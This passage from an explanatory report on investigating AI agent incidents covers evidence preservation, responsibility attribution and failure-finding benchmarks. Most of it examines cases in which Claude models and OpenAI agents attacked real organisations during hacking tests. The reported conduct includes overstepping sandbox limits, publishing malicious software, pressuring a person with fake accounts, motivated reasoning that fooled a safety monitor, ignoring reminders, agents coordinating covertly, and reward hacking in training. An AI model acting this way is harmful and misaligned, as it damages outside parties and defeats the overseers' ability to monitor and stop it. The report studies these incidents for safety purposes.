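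- the sampling settings, such as the temperature and the random seed
- the state of the outside world, including the web pages, accounts and files the agent could reach

Even with a complete set of evidence, running an agent again may not produce the same output, because small rounding differences can change a model's answer. A company that rents a model may also be unable to keep using the original version, since providers can change the weights without notice. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, therefore calls a rerun "a new experiment, not a reproduction".

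The state of the outside world is the hardest part to preserve because most of it belongs to other people. The seller can edit the page at any time, and whoever planted the text has a reason to remove it. Trout and colleagues note that the page may have disappeared by the time anyone investigates. The agent's purchase also changes that state, since the scale may now be out of stock and the hospital's account contains a new order.

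Saved tool responses solve part of this problem. During a rerun, the harness can give the agent the recorded page instead of contacting the shop. This works as long as the agent makes the same requests as before. If the agent opens a different product, there is no recorded response, and the investigator has to use the live shop or make up a response. Deleting the planted text may well change the agent's requests, so saved responses can be missing at the point where the rerun becomes informative.

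### Flight recorders for robots and agents

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) explains that it would store the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning as well as ordinary data, so that an investigator could see why the robot made a wrong decision. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) lists sensor inputs, motor commands and the AI's high-level decisions among the things to record. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues set out a draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022).

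The idea has been tried in at least one simulated accident. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged an accident with a volunteer wearing a robotic exoskeleton. Other volunteers investigated it by comparing the recorder's data with what the wearer and witnesses said in interviews. This tested the procedure, but a staged accident cannot show how often the recorder would reveal the cause of a real one. Designers also have to decide in advance what to record and where to store it, which *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) describes as difficult.

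A flight recorder is trustworthy partly because the airline does not control it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that the manufacturer seals the recorder and an independent investigator opens it, whereas an agent's log is more like a logbook written by the crew. The paper proposes keeping the log but adding evidence from secure hardware to confirm the identity of the system that wrote it.

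### Audita

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) combines a protected record with a method for assigning responsibility when several agents, machines or people contributed to an accident. Every message between them records its author, the earlier messages it responds to and its intended effect. The author signs it with a secret cryptographic key, and a recorder seals the messages in batches so that later changes are detectable. Someone could still delete a message, but the seal and any later messages that refer to it would reveal the deletion.

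After an accident, Audita works backwards through the record:

1. It discards commands whose effects never reached the accident.
2. It looks for minimal sets of the remaining commands without which the accident would not have happened. An order that someone should have given but didn't, such as an emergency stop, counts as an event too.
3. It reruns the events without each set and reports the set as a cause only if the risk of the accident falls by a margin chosen beforehand.

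The degree of responsibility is 1/(|*X*| + |*W*|), where |*X*| is the number of events in the set and |*W*| is the number of other events that the analysis must hold fixed. In the scenarios that Du and Chen tested, |*W*| is zero. Suppose two agents each tell a robot arm to start, and either command alone would have injured a worker. Removing one command changes nothing but removing both prevents the injury, so |*X*| is 2 and each agent's responsibility is one half. If the arm needed both commands to start, removing either would prevent the injury, and each agent's responsibility would be 1. The degrees therefore need not add up to 1. Audita classifies an agent as culpable only if it was a cause and also broke a duty registered beforehand.

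Du and Chen first tested this on teams of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems, in which three solvers worked on each problem and an aggregator combined their answers. The researchers inserted faults and measured how far each method's assignment of responsibility was from the correct one. The error was 0.589 for a language model asked to identify the source of the failure, 0.223 for the best other method and 0.159 for the version of Audita that had no access to the correct answers to the problems.

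The comparison favours Audita because the correct assignments follow the same theory of responsibility as Audita does, including the duties. In 138 of 145 failures, the aggregator shared responsibility with a solver because it had a duty to combine the answers properly. Without the duties, Audita's error rose to 0.408. When Du and Chen changed the duties but not the facts, the finding of who was culpable changed in about 70 percent of cases.

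The other test used simulated factory accidents modelled on 42 public reports of accidents involving robots. Audita assigned responsibility perfectly in all five main patterns, while language-model judges often failed when two agents shared the blame or when someone had failed to act. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita blamed no one, while the judges blamed someone every time, although they could answer "NONE". Audita's perfect scores are weak evidence of how it would perform in real factories, because Du and Chen calculated the correct answers by rerunning the same simulation. They have not yet tested Audita on physical robots or commercial systems.

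The protection against tampering may be more immediately useful. When the researchers added forged messages to an unsigned copy of the record, an innocent party was blamed in all 450 trials. The forgeries had no effect on the signed version. But Audita covers only messages that pass through its record. When the researchers moved 31 percent of the coordination outside it, Audita could no longer trace part of the responsibility, though it still did not assign any to the wrong party.

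Exact reruns also require a company to control the model's weights and process one request at a time. With a rented model, Audita can only repeat the rerun many times and estimate the effect. Audita loses most of its advantage when a log cannot be rerun. On a set of such logs, it identified the right agent in 40.8 percent of cases, compared with 41 to 51 percent for language-model judges.

### Finding the faulty step automatically

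Those logs came from Who&When, the benchmark that *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced for automated failure attribution. The task is to read the transcript of a failed run from one of 127 multi-agent systems and name the agent and the step responsible. The best accuracy at the time was 53.5 percent for the agent and 14.2 percent for the step. The step is hard to find because, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes, an early bad decision may have no visible consequences until many steps later.

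Newer models do better on Who&When but still struggle with long transcripts. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 recorded steps. In half of them, at least 48 steps followed the original error. In one run, an agent planning a trip recorded a nightly room price as the total for two nights. Later checks corrected a different mistake in the budget but left this one in place.

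Five existing methods, all using the same language model, found the exact step in 30 to 36 percent of the Who&When runs but in only 3 to 13 percent of the longer ones. Length may not be the only reason, since the tasks differ too. A new method, which checks whether an agent introduced an error or inherited it from an earlier instruction, found the exact step in 24.1 percent of the longer runs and was within five steps of it in 37.4 percent. It named the responsible agent in 51.1 percent, but always naming the agent most often responsible in each type of task would have been right in 40.3 percent.

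People also find it difficult to identify the faulty step. When two annotators independently read the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3 percent of the time, and in 38.1 percent of comparisons their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements before the benchmark's release. Some runs may have no single faulty step, just as a vague request and planted text could both have led to the wrong scale.

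Higher scores on other benchmarks can be misleading. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs. Its developers made each one by inserting one error into a successful run and kept it only if the run then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This gives each failure a known cause, but Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that the insertion can leave traces. In one group of 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped right after the inserted error. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning was therefore right 99.7 percent of the time without using the content of the reasoning, compared with 58.8 percent for GPT-4.1, a general language model.

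Models trained on these runs scored at least 99.7 percent, but they had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped. When Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

A different benchmark, AFTraj, mixes inserted errors with natural ones. There, GPT-4.1 and a simple program that looks only at the words of the current step both scored 50.3 percent overall:

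| | Inserted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Simple word-based program | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |

The two columns covered different types of task, which may explain part of the contrast. But real accidents involve natural errors, so an investigator should give more weight to results on those. At present, investigators can use these tools to decide where to start reading a long transcript, but the tools are wrong too often to establish who or what was responsible.

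### The costs of keeping records

The complete log of a hospital's purchasing agent could contain prices, passwords and details about patients. Sidhu and colleagues note that removing names does not fully protect people, because attackers can sometimes work out identities from what remains. Developers therefore delete many logs quickly. In May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing.

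If logs are kept only briefly, evidence may be deleted before anyone knows there was an incident. Anthropic discovered Claude's false murder tip ten weeks after the model sent it, when a log with a 30-day limit would already have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping records longer when an agent handles money or has access to someone's accounts, and giving outsiders only redacted versions unless an investigation needs more.

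Storage is a smaller obstacle for text. Audita's record of a complete simulated incident takes 118 kilobytes, so a million such records would need 118 gigabytes. An investigator also needs copies of web pages, screenshots and databases to reconstruct the world outside the agent, and these take far more space.

Trade secrets limit what developers will share. System prompts, harness code and training records can be confidential, and examining a model's internal calculations requires extensive access to the model. Ezell and colleagues propose letting investigators work on the developer's premises or through a restricted connection. Companies may also fear that a detailed record will be used against them in court. Trout and colleagues report that in cyber insurance, this fear has led companies to hide investigation findings.

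Many companies that use agents could not provide all the evidence because they rent the underlying model. Trout and colleagues discuss an insurer that refuses to cover errors originating in a rented model. To apply this exclusion, the insurer has to distinguish the model's errors from mistakes by the company that built the agent. It could run the same prompts on the model without the harness and check the system prompt and any additional training data, but few claims would be large enough to justify the work.

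If the hospital's agent runs on a rented model, several organisations hold different parts of the evidence about the scale. The hospital has the nurse's request, the company that built the agent has the harness logs, the model's developer has the weights and training records, and the seller has the web page. The hospital may be able to check only whether the nurse asked for kilograms, unless the others have kept their records and agree to share them.

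## How can investigators find out why an AI system acted as it did?

Even a complete transcript may not explain why an agent acted as it did. Anthropic had complete transcripts when it investigated four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic could also rerun the models and examine their internal calculations, but it still changed its main conclusion within six weeks.

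### The four incidents

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of data. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access but did not list the systems it was allowed to attack. Claude did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* notes in a correction that the models therefore did not "escape".

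| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Got into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Mistook a real company for the fictional target and took user data; in one run it also deleted an account | In the run studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
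| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Got into an outside company's systems after its own target had shut down | It recognised a real company and stopped |

The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up. The command for ending the task did not work because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to end the task seven more times during the run, but it also kept looking for other ways to complete it, which led it to the outsider's machine.

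Investigators using CAST would list the open connection, the vague instructions and the broken command as contributing factors. They would also have to establish what the models contributed.

### Searching for cases

Anthropic began looking for such incidents on July 23, 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had got into Hugging Face's systems. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents by the next day. But the AI agent it relied on to search the transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the missing runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They included the Opus 4.6 incident, which had happened in January.

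Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2 percent), and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four again is only modest evidence that the search was thorough. If detections were independent, a search that caught half of such incidents would find all four only 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴), but one that caught three quarters would do so 32 percent of the time (0.75⁴). The four also came from the same company's tests, so a search that found one may have been unusually likely to find the others. Milder cases certainly remained, since Anthropic discovered Claude's false murder tip only after publishing the results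 of this search.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could search on this scale.

### The revised diagnosis

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been misinformed about the internet, and in their chains of thought they mostly described the systems they found as being part of the exercise. Anthropic concluded that the models had acted on a false but arguably reasonable belief.

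Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) reached a different conclusion. It identified two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to complete its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

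Anthropic maintains that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. The open connection explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they continued after seeing signs that the systems were real. To study that, Anthropic used four methods, mainly on the three incidents it had disclosed in July.

### Reading the chain of thought

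The most direct method is to read what the model wrote before each action. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then reasoned that the concern did not apply. It did not recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the websites' identities, and it took the systems' 2026 date as a sign that the environment was staged. When security companies' scanners later installed its software, it described them as scripted characters in the exercise.

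A chain of thought may leave out things that influence the model, and it can mislead the reader. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through one of its monitors, an AI model that looks for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages, actions and results, it flagged about 50 percent.

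To check whether the model's reasoning fitted the evidence, Anthropic showed each tool output from the run separately to other copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified about 1 percent as signs of a real system, described 72 percent as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27 percent.

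This suggests bias, but the comparison is not entirely fair. The copies saw each output without the preceding context, whereas the model in the run had been told that it had no internet access. Suppose that statement made a simulation 99 times as probable as the real internet. An output that a real system is four times as likely to produce as a simulated one would then raise the probability of the real internet only from 1 percent to about 4 percent, so the model could reasonably discount a single such output.

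It could not keep doing so if the outputs were independent evidence, because ten of them would multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, about a million. But they were not independent, since a good simulation would look real throughout. The stronger evidence of bias is that Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, even when its plan led it to search for money, which such an exercise is unlikely to include.

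### Asking follow-up questions

Investigators can also cut a transcript off at any point, insert a question as if a person had interrupted, and see how the model answers. They can repeat this many times without affecting the original run.

Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging this possibility was highest, at up to 88 percent, shortly after the model committed to publishing the software, around action 70. It fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the software, around action 1,400.

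An AI system's answers about its own actions can depend on how the question is asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27 percent when told that its answer was a private note that the operators would not read. When it had admitted some possibility of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it switched to saying that the environment was certainly simulated in 56 percent of cases. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent.

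Leading questions make a model's answers particularly hard to interpret. Opus 4.7 said in 75 percent of its answers that it was authorised to access the real company's system. Anthropic then asked who had given permission and whether the permission covered a real company's live system, and the model conceded every time that it did not. The model may have recognised its mistake, but a model that tends to agree with its questioner would have given the same answer.

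### Reading internal activations

A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing text. Anthropic used two tools to search these activations for information that did not appear in the model's words. One, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a written description. The other, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word, such as "perhaps".

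When Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the template lens found signs of uncertainty words at 11.6 percent of positions in the text, compared with 8.2 percent in similar control passages. The model also explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of these, or 19 percent, the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real. It is hard to tell whether 19 percent is high without knowing how often the autoencoder produces such descriptions by mistake.

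An autoencoder's descriptions can contain invented details and are open to interpretation. For some of Mythos 5's answers, the tool described the model as "building a justification for continuing". This phrase could reveal a hidden motive, or it could describe the answer itself, in which the model argued that its actions were harmless. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

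### Resampling edited transcripts

In resampling, investigators rerun a model many times from the same point in a transcript, with and without a particular change. The effect of the change is the difference in how often the model then takes a given action. Unlike reading the chain of thought or asking the model follow-up questions, resampling does not depend on the model's account of its behaviour.

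If the seller's page contained planted text, an investigator could estimate how much it contributed to the hospital agent's ordering the wrong scale by rerunning the agent with and without that text. The agent might order the wrong scale in 14 of 20 reruns with the original page (70 percent) and in 8 of 20 with the planted text removed (40 percent). The estimated effect of the text would then be a 30 percentage point increase in the rate of wrong orders.

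Chance could account for some of this difference. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *n* is the number of reruns in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*] = √[(0.7 × 0.3)/20 + (0.4 × 0.6)/20] = 0.15.

An approximate 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so here it runs from about 1 to 59 points. The text probably had an effect, but that effect could be tiny or very large. With 200 reruns in each group and the same rates, the interval would run from about 21 to 39 points. The agent also ordered the wrong scale in 40 percent of the reruns without the planted text, so the text cannot be the only cause.

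More reruns reduce the uncertainty only for that point in that transcript. They do not show how the agent would behave on another day with another page. In Anthropic's longer reruns, another Claude model had to invent the tools' responses, which may have been unrealistic. Each rerun also started partway through, with the model's earlier actions already in the transcript, so the model may simply have continued a pattern.

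### What changed Mythos 5's actions

Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to its plan, adding technical signs that the internet was real. These signs raised the share of reruns in which the model said the internet might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. But it continued to act outside the sandbox in about 45 percent of reruns with or without the added signs. In one rerun, it wrote that it was looking at the real site "or a very complete simulation" and would proceed regardless.

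In another experiment, Anthropic added a line stating unambiguously that the system was on the public internet. The model then never tried to publish the software by the original route, although in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. So whether the system was real did affect the model's actions, but only when there was almost no room for doubt. This fits recklessness better than complete indifference, since the model was willing to act while acknowledging that the target might be real.

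Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Position of the reminder | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the model's next turn | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model's own recent activity outweighs an instruction. The experiment shows that the reminder's position matters, but does not fully explain why. An earlier reminder was further back in the text and was followed by turns in which the model carried on. The model may have given less weight to older text or copied its own apparent disregard for the reminder.

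### Similar incidents, different causes

Resampling also showed that the incidents did not all have the same cause. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In reruns from the unedited transcript, it went on to access or attack the company's site about 69 percent of the time. More evidence that the company was real had little effect. The rate was still 67 percent after the addition of a registration record showing a long-established business. Evidence that access was forbidden had a much larger effect. A notice on the site prohibiting access reduced the rate to 23 percent, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read pages or data. A direct message from the operator forbidding access reduced the rate to zero.

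When Anthropic reran the internal research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of reruns. The original run, in which it stopped by itself, had seemed the most reassuring case, and in July Anthropic gave it as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models.

The system might have stopped eventually. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have stopped within 500 actions about 94 percent of the time. But if the same cause kept it going from one stretch to the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

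The design of the test also contributed to the model's persistence, because the original instructions gave it no way to end an impossible task without a penalty. After Anthropic changed the instructions to allow this, the model was rerun from the point where it discovered that its target had shut down, and it gave up within four turns every time.

### The British investigation

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated a separate incident involving Mythos 5. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a hacking test on July 28, 2026. In the most serious run, the model had tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project and had created fake accounts to pressure that person. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm. Anthropic notes in its own assessment that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access,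 so a mistakenly open connection could not explain this case.

When an agent's transcript gets too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from there. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's owner was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation.

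After about four edits, Mythos 5 said in most reruns that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every rerun, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 reruns (12 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 30 percent). In Anthropic's experiment, an unambiguous statement had always stopped the original action. That statement was in the latest output, whereas AISI's warning was in a summary of earlier work, so position may again explain the difference.

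Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for calling the owner simulated. For example, it inferred that the owner was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the owner was simulated, and describe their use as "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability does not explain the errors.

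AISI's results support Anthropic's diagnosis, although the two organisations discussed their findings while they worked. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently and will also review AISI's, but it does not appear to have published findings as of early December 2026. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses a different document and is based only on that document. Anthropic has released a redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so other researchers can check at least part of its analysis.

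### Do newer models behave better?

Both organisations built simulated hacking exercises to test whether other models would act in the same way. Anthropic also tested whether models would try to leave a sandbox during ordinary programming work. The results for Mythos 5 and two later models were:

| Behaviour | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise (Anthropic) | 82% | 31% | 33% |
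| Attempt to leave the sandbox (Anthropic) | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI) | 60% | 1% | 0.3% |

Anthropic warns that its rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test, because it used another AI model to try to provoke bad behaviour. The ranking of Mythos 5 as the worst of the three is more reliable than the exact figures.

The newer models may have behaved better because their training changed or because they suspected they were being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2 percent of AISI's runs, while later Claude models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on the explanation. AISI's researchers say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

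Test results could look worse than they should if a model suspects that its environment is simulated. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly saying that the environment was simulated. A model that attacks only fake targets may be harmless in practice, but only if it consistently recognizes which targets are fake, and Mythos 5 could not reliably tell the difference.

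Anthropic also gave the newer models the real incident transcripts and let them choose the next step. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, that model declined to proceed in about 23 percent of reruns, Mythos 5.1 in about 85 percent and Opus 5 in all of them. But in the internal model's transcript, Opus 5 almost always continued the attack. The outputs in these transcripts came from real systems, which avoids one weakness of the simulations. However, the models were continuing another model's work and chose only one step, so the results do not show whether they would have got into the same situation on their own.

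### Looking for a cause in training

Resampling can show which details of a transcript affect an action, but not how the model acquired its tendencies. Anthropic therefore searched its training records for biased reasoning and found milder forms of it in about 2 to 3 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes. In the most common form, the model broke a rule because the automatic tests would not check it. In about 0.025 percent of episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that the website or application was simulated, which was true in training.

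A plausible cause is that much of a model's training takes place in simulations, so it may learn to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure. But biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on, as it should have if training had consistently rewarded it. Anthropic found no single root cause and cannot fully explain why Mythos 5 was worse than other models.

The investigation found that training tasks Anthropic had prepared but left out would probably have helped. The tasks were impossible to complete, and they rewarded the model for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks and another without them, then released the version without them because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

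A later experiment compared two models that had continued training from the same point. The one trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), while the released version of Mythos 5 scored 4.1. The shared starting point had scored 5.2, so the tendency already existed at that point, and both forms of further training reduced it. Leaving out the tasks contributed to the bias that remained in the released model.

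### What does "why" mean for a model?

People usually explain an action by saying what someone believed and wanted. In July, Anthropic explained Claude's actions this way, saying that Claude wanted to complete the exercise and believed the internet was simulated. But a belief should help to predict both what someone says and what they do. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5's statements changed but its actions did not. Either its statements did not express what guided its actions, or it was prepared to act despite the doubt it expressed.

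The word "believed" works better for Opus 4.7, as long as it means a pattern in how the model responds to evidence and not a human state of mind. If the model assumed that it had permission, evidence against permission should change its behaviour more than evidence that the company was real, and resampling confirmed this. The pattern was unstable, though, because the model gave up the assumption as soon as someone asked who had given permission. Anthropic acknowledges that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

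"Motivated reasoning" raises a similar difficulty because it implies a motive. Järviniemi and colleagues think the likely motive was to complete the assigned task, but say this is hard to analyse. Recklessness is easier to establish because it does not require knowing what the model believed. In one follow-up exchange, Mythos 5 estimated a 5 percent chance that its target was real. When Anthropic asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered its estimate to 2 percent or less and continued. Continuing an attack at those odds would be reckless even if the estimate were sincere.

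The distinction affects what investigators recommend. If a false belief about the internet had been the only cause, accurate instructions would have prevented the attack. But after three further turns, a clear reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in only 40 percent of reruns.

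## What did the investigations of the Hugging Face incident find?

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Unlike the agents in Anthropic's four incidents, which worked separately, OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate. This made the incident far larger and harder to reconstruct. OpenAI published a technical report on its own investigation on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, reports the results of an outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

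The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI gave the tasks to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also a public product, and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. It switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access.

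On July 8, agents got onto the internet and began leaving messages for one another on an internal OpenAI service. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They started with login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. From there they reached the company's production systems, where they took more credentials, four private code repositories and some private data. About 95 percent of the agents ran the research model.

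OpenAI did not know about the attack, so it did not stop it. Early on July 12, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

### Missed warnings

OpenAI's report includes a detailed timeline, which shows several occasions when its staff saw part of the problem:

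| Date | What staff saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was exchanging messages with others and using the internet without permission | The report describes no response |
| June 27 | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym but advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | The service that carried the messages had failed under the agents' heavy use, and agents had gained administrator control of it | Engineers took it offline and repaired it; hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
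| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had breached its systems | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems | Staff began stopping the tests within six hours |
| July 20 | Evidence linked the agents to the breach | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and disclosed the incident publicly on July 21 |

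The June alert came two weeks before the first breach of Hugging Face, and the staff who handled it correctly identified the source. They may have thought that suspicious network activity was normal for a hacking test. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some signals could have led to an earlier response. It does not say how many similar alerts the staff received from harmless tests, which readers would need to know to judge the decision fairly.

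The July 5 response is harder to defend, because by then engineers knew that agents had taken control of an internal service. They repaired the flaw the agents had used and removed a shared credential, but the leaders of incident response did not realise that the agents were communicating, or how much this mattered. By July 8, agents were back on the internet through a different weakness. OpenAI had repaired a real flaw, whereas AECL probably redesigned a part that had not failed when it changed the Therac-25's turntable switch. But OpenAI's repair did not change the agents' reasons to look for another flaw.

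OpenAI discovered the break-in at Hugging Face partly by luck. The July 19 alert was about actions its agents had taken inside OpenAI's own network, which were not part of the attack. While investigating those actions, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after its own breach. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the agents' storage account. Because the two companies kept separate records, the match is strong evidence that they were investigating the same event.

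OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI monitors that read agents' chains of thought. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so this incident is an easy test of the current system. METR later reported that two researchers spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities.

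### Contributing factors at each level

Neither investigation used CAST, but their findings fit the levels of a control structure like the one for the Tempe crash. The last column shows whether the outside inquiry examined each level.

| Level | Contributing factor | Main evidence | Outside inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | No clear rules on when to stop a test and who decides | The rules OpenAI is now writing | No |
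| Monitoring and response | Staff saw warnings but did not connect them | The timeline from May to July | No |
| Training | Rewards for breaking out of a task's limits | OpenAI's review of training records | No |
| Test design | Tasks with no intended solution, large budgets and reduced safeguards | The tasks that agents discussed | Partly |
| Infrastructure | Separate sandboxes used one shared service | The agents' messages | Partly |
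| Agents | Many continued after recognising that the attack was out of bounds | Transcripts | Yes |

The clearest number concerns the tasks. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. Yet 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

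(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

This association is strong, but it does not separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of having more time. An agent that cannot solve its task keeps working, so it has longer to discover the messages. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. Because OpenAI set those budgets, this is fairly good evidence that persistence itself had an effect. A better experiment would give agents solvable and unsolvable tasks with the same budget, but neither report describes one.

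Training could explain why agents responded to an obstacle by looking for a way around it. OpenAI searched its training records and found cases of reward hacking. In one, an agent had to recreate a program it could not see. It got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no function for that. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and also received a reward. Agents increasingly looked for such workarounds during one of the training runs that produced the research model. They also learned in training to leave each other unauthorised messages. The overall rate of these messages stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply.

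These records show that training rewarded similar behaviour before the incident. Investigators usually have less evidence than this, but the records do not show how much the rewards contributed to the incident. OpenAI reports no model trained without the faulty rewards for comparison, whereas Anthropic compared two models trained on different numbers of impossible tasks.

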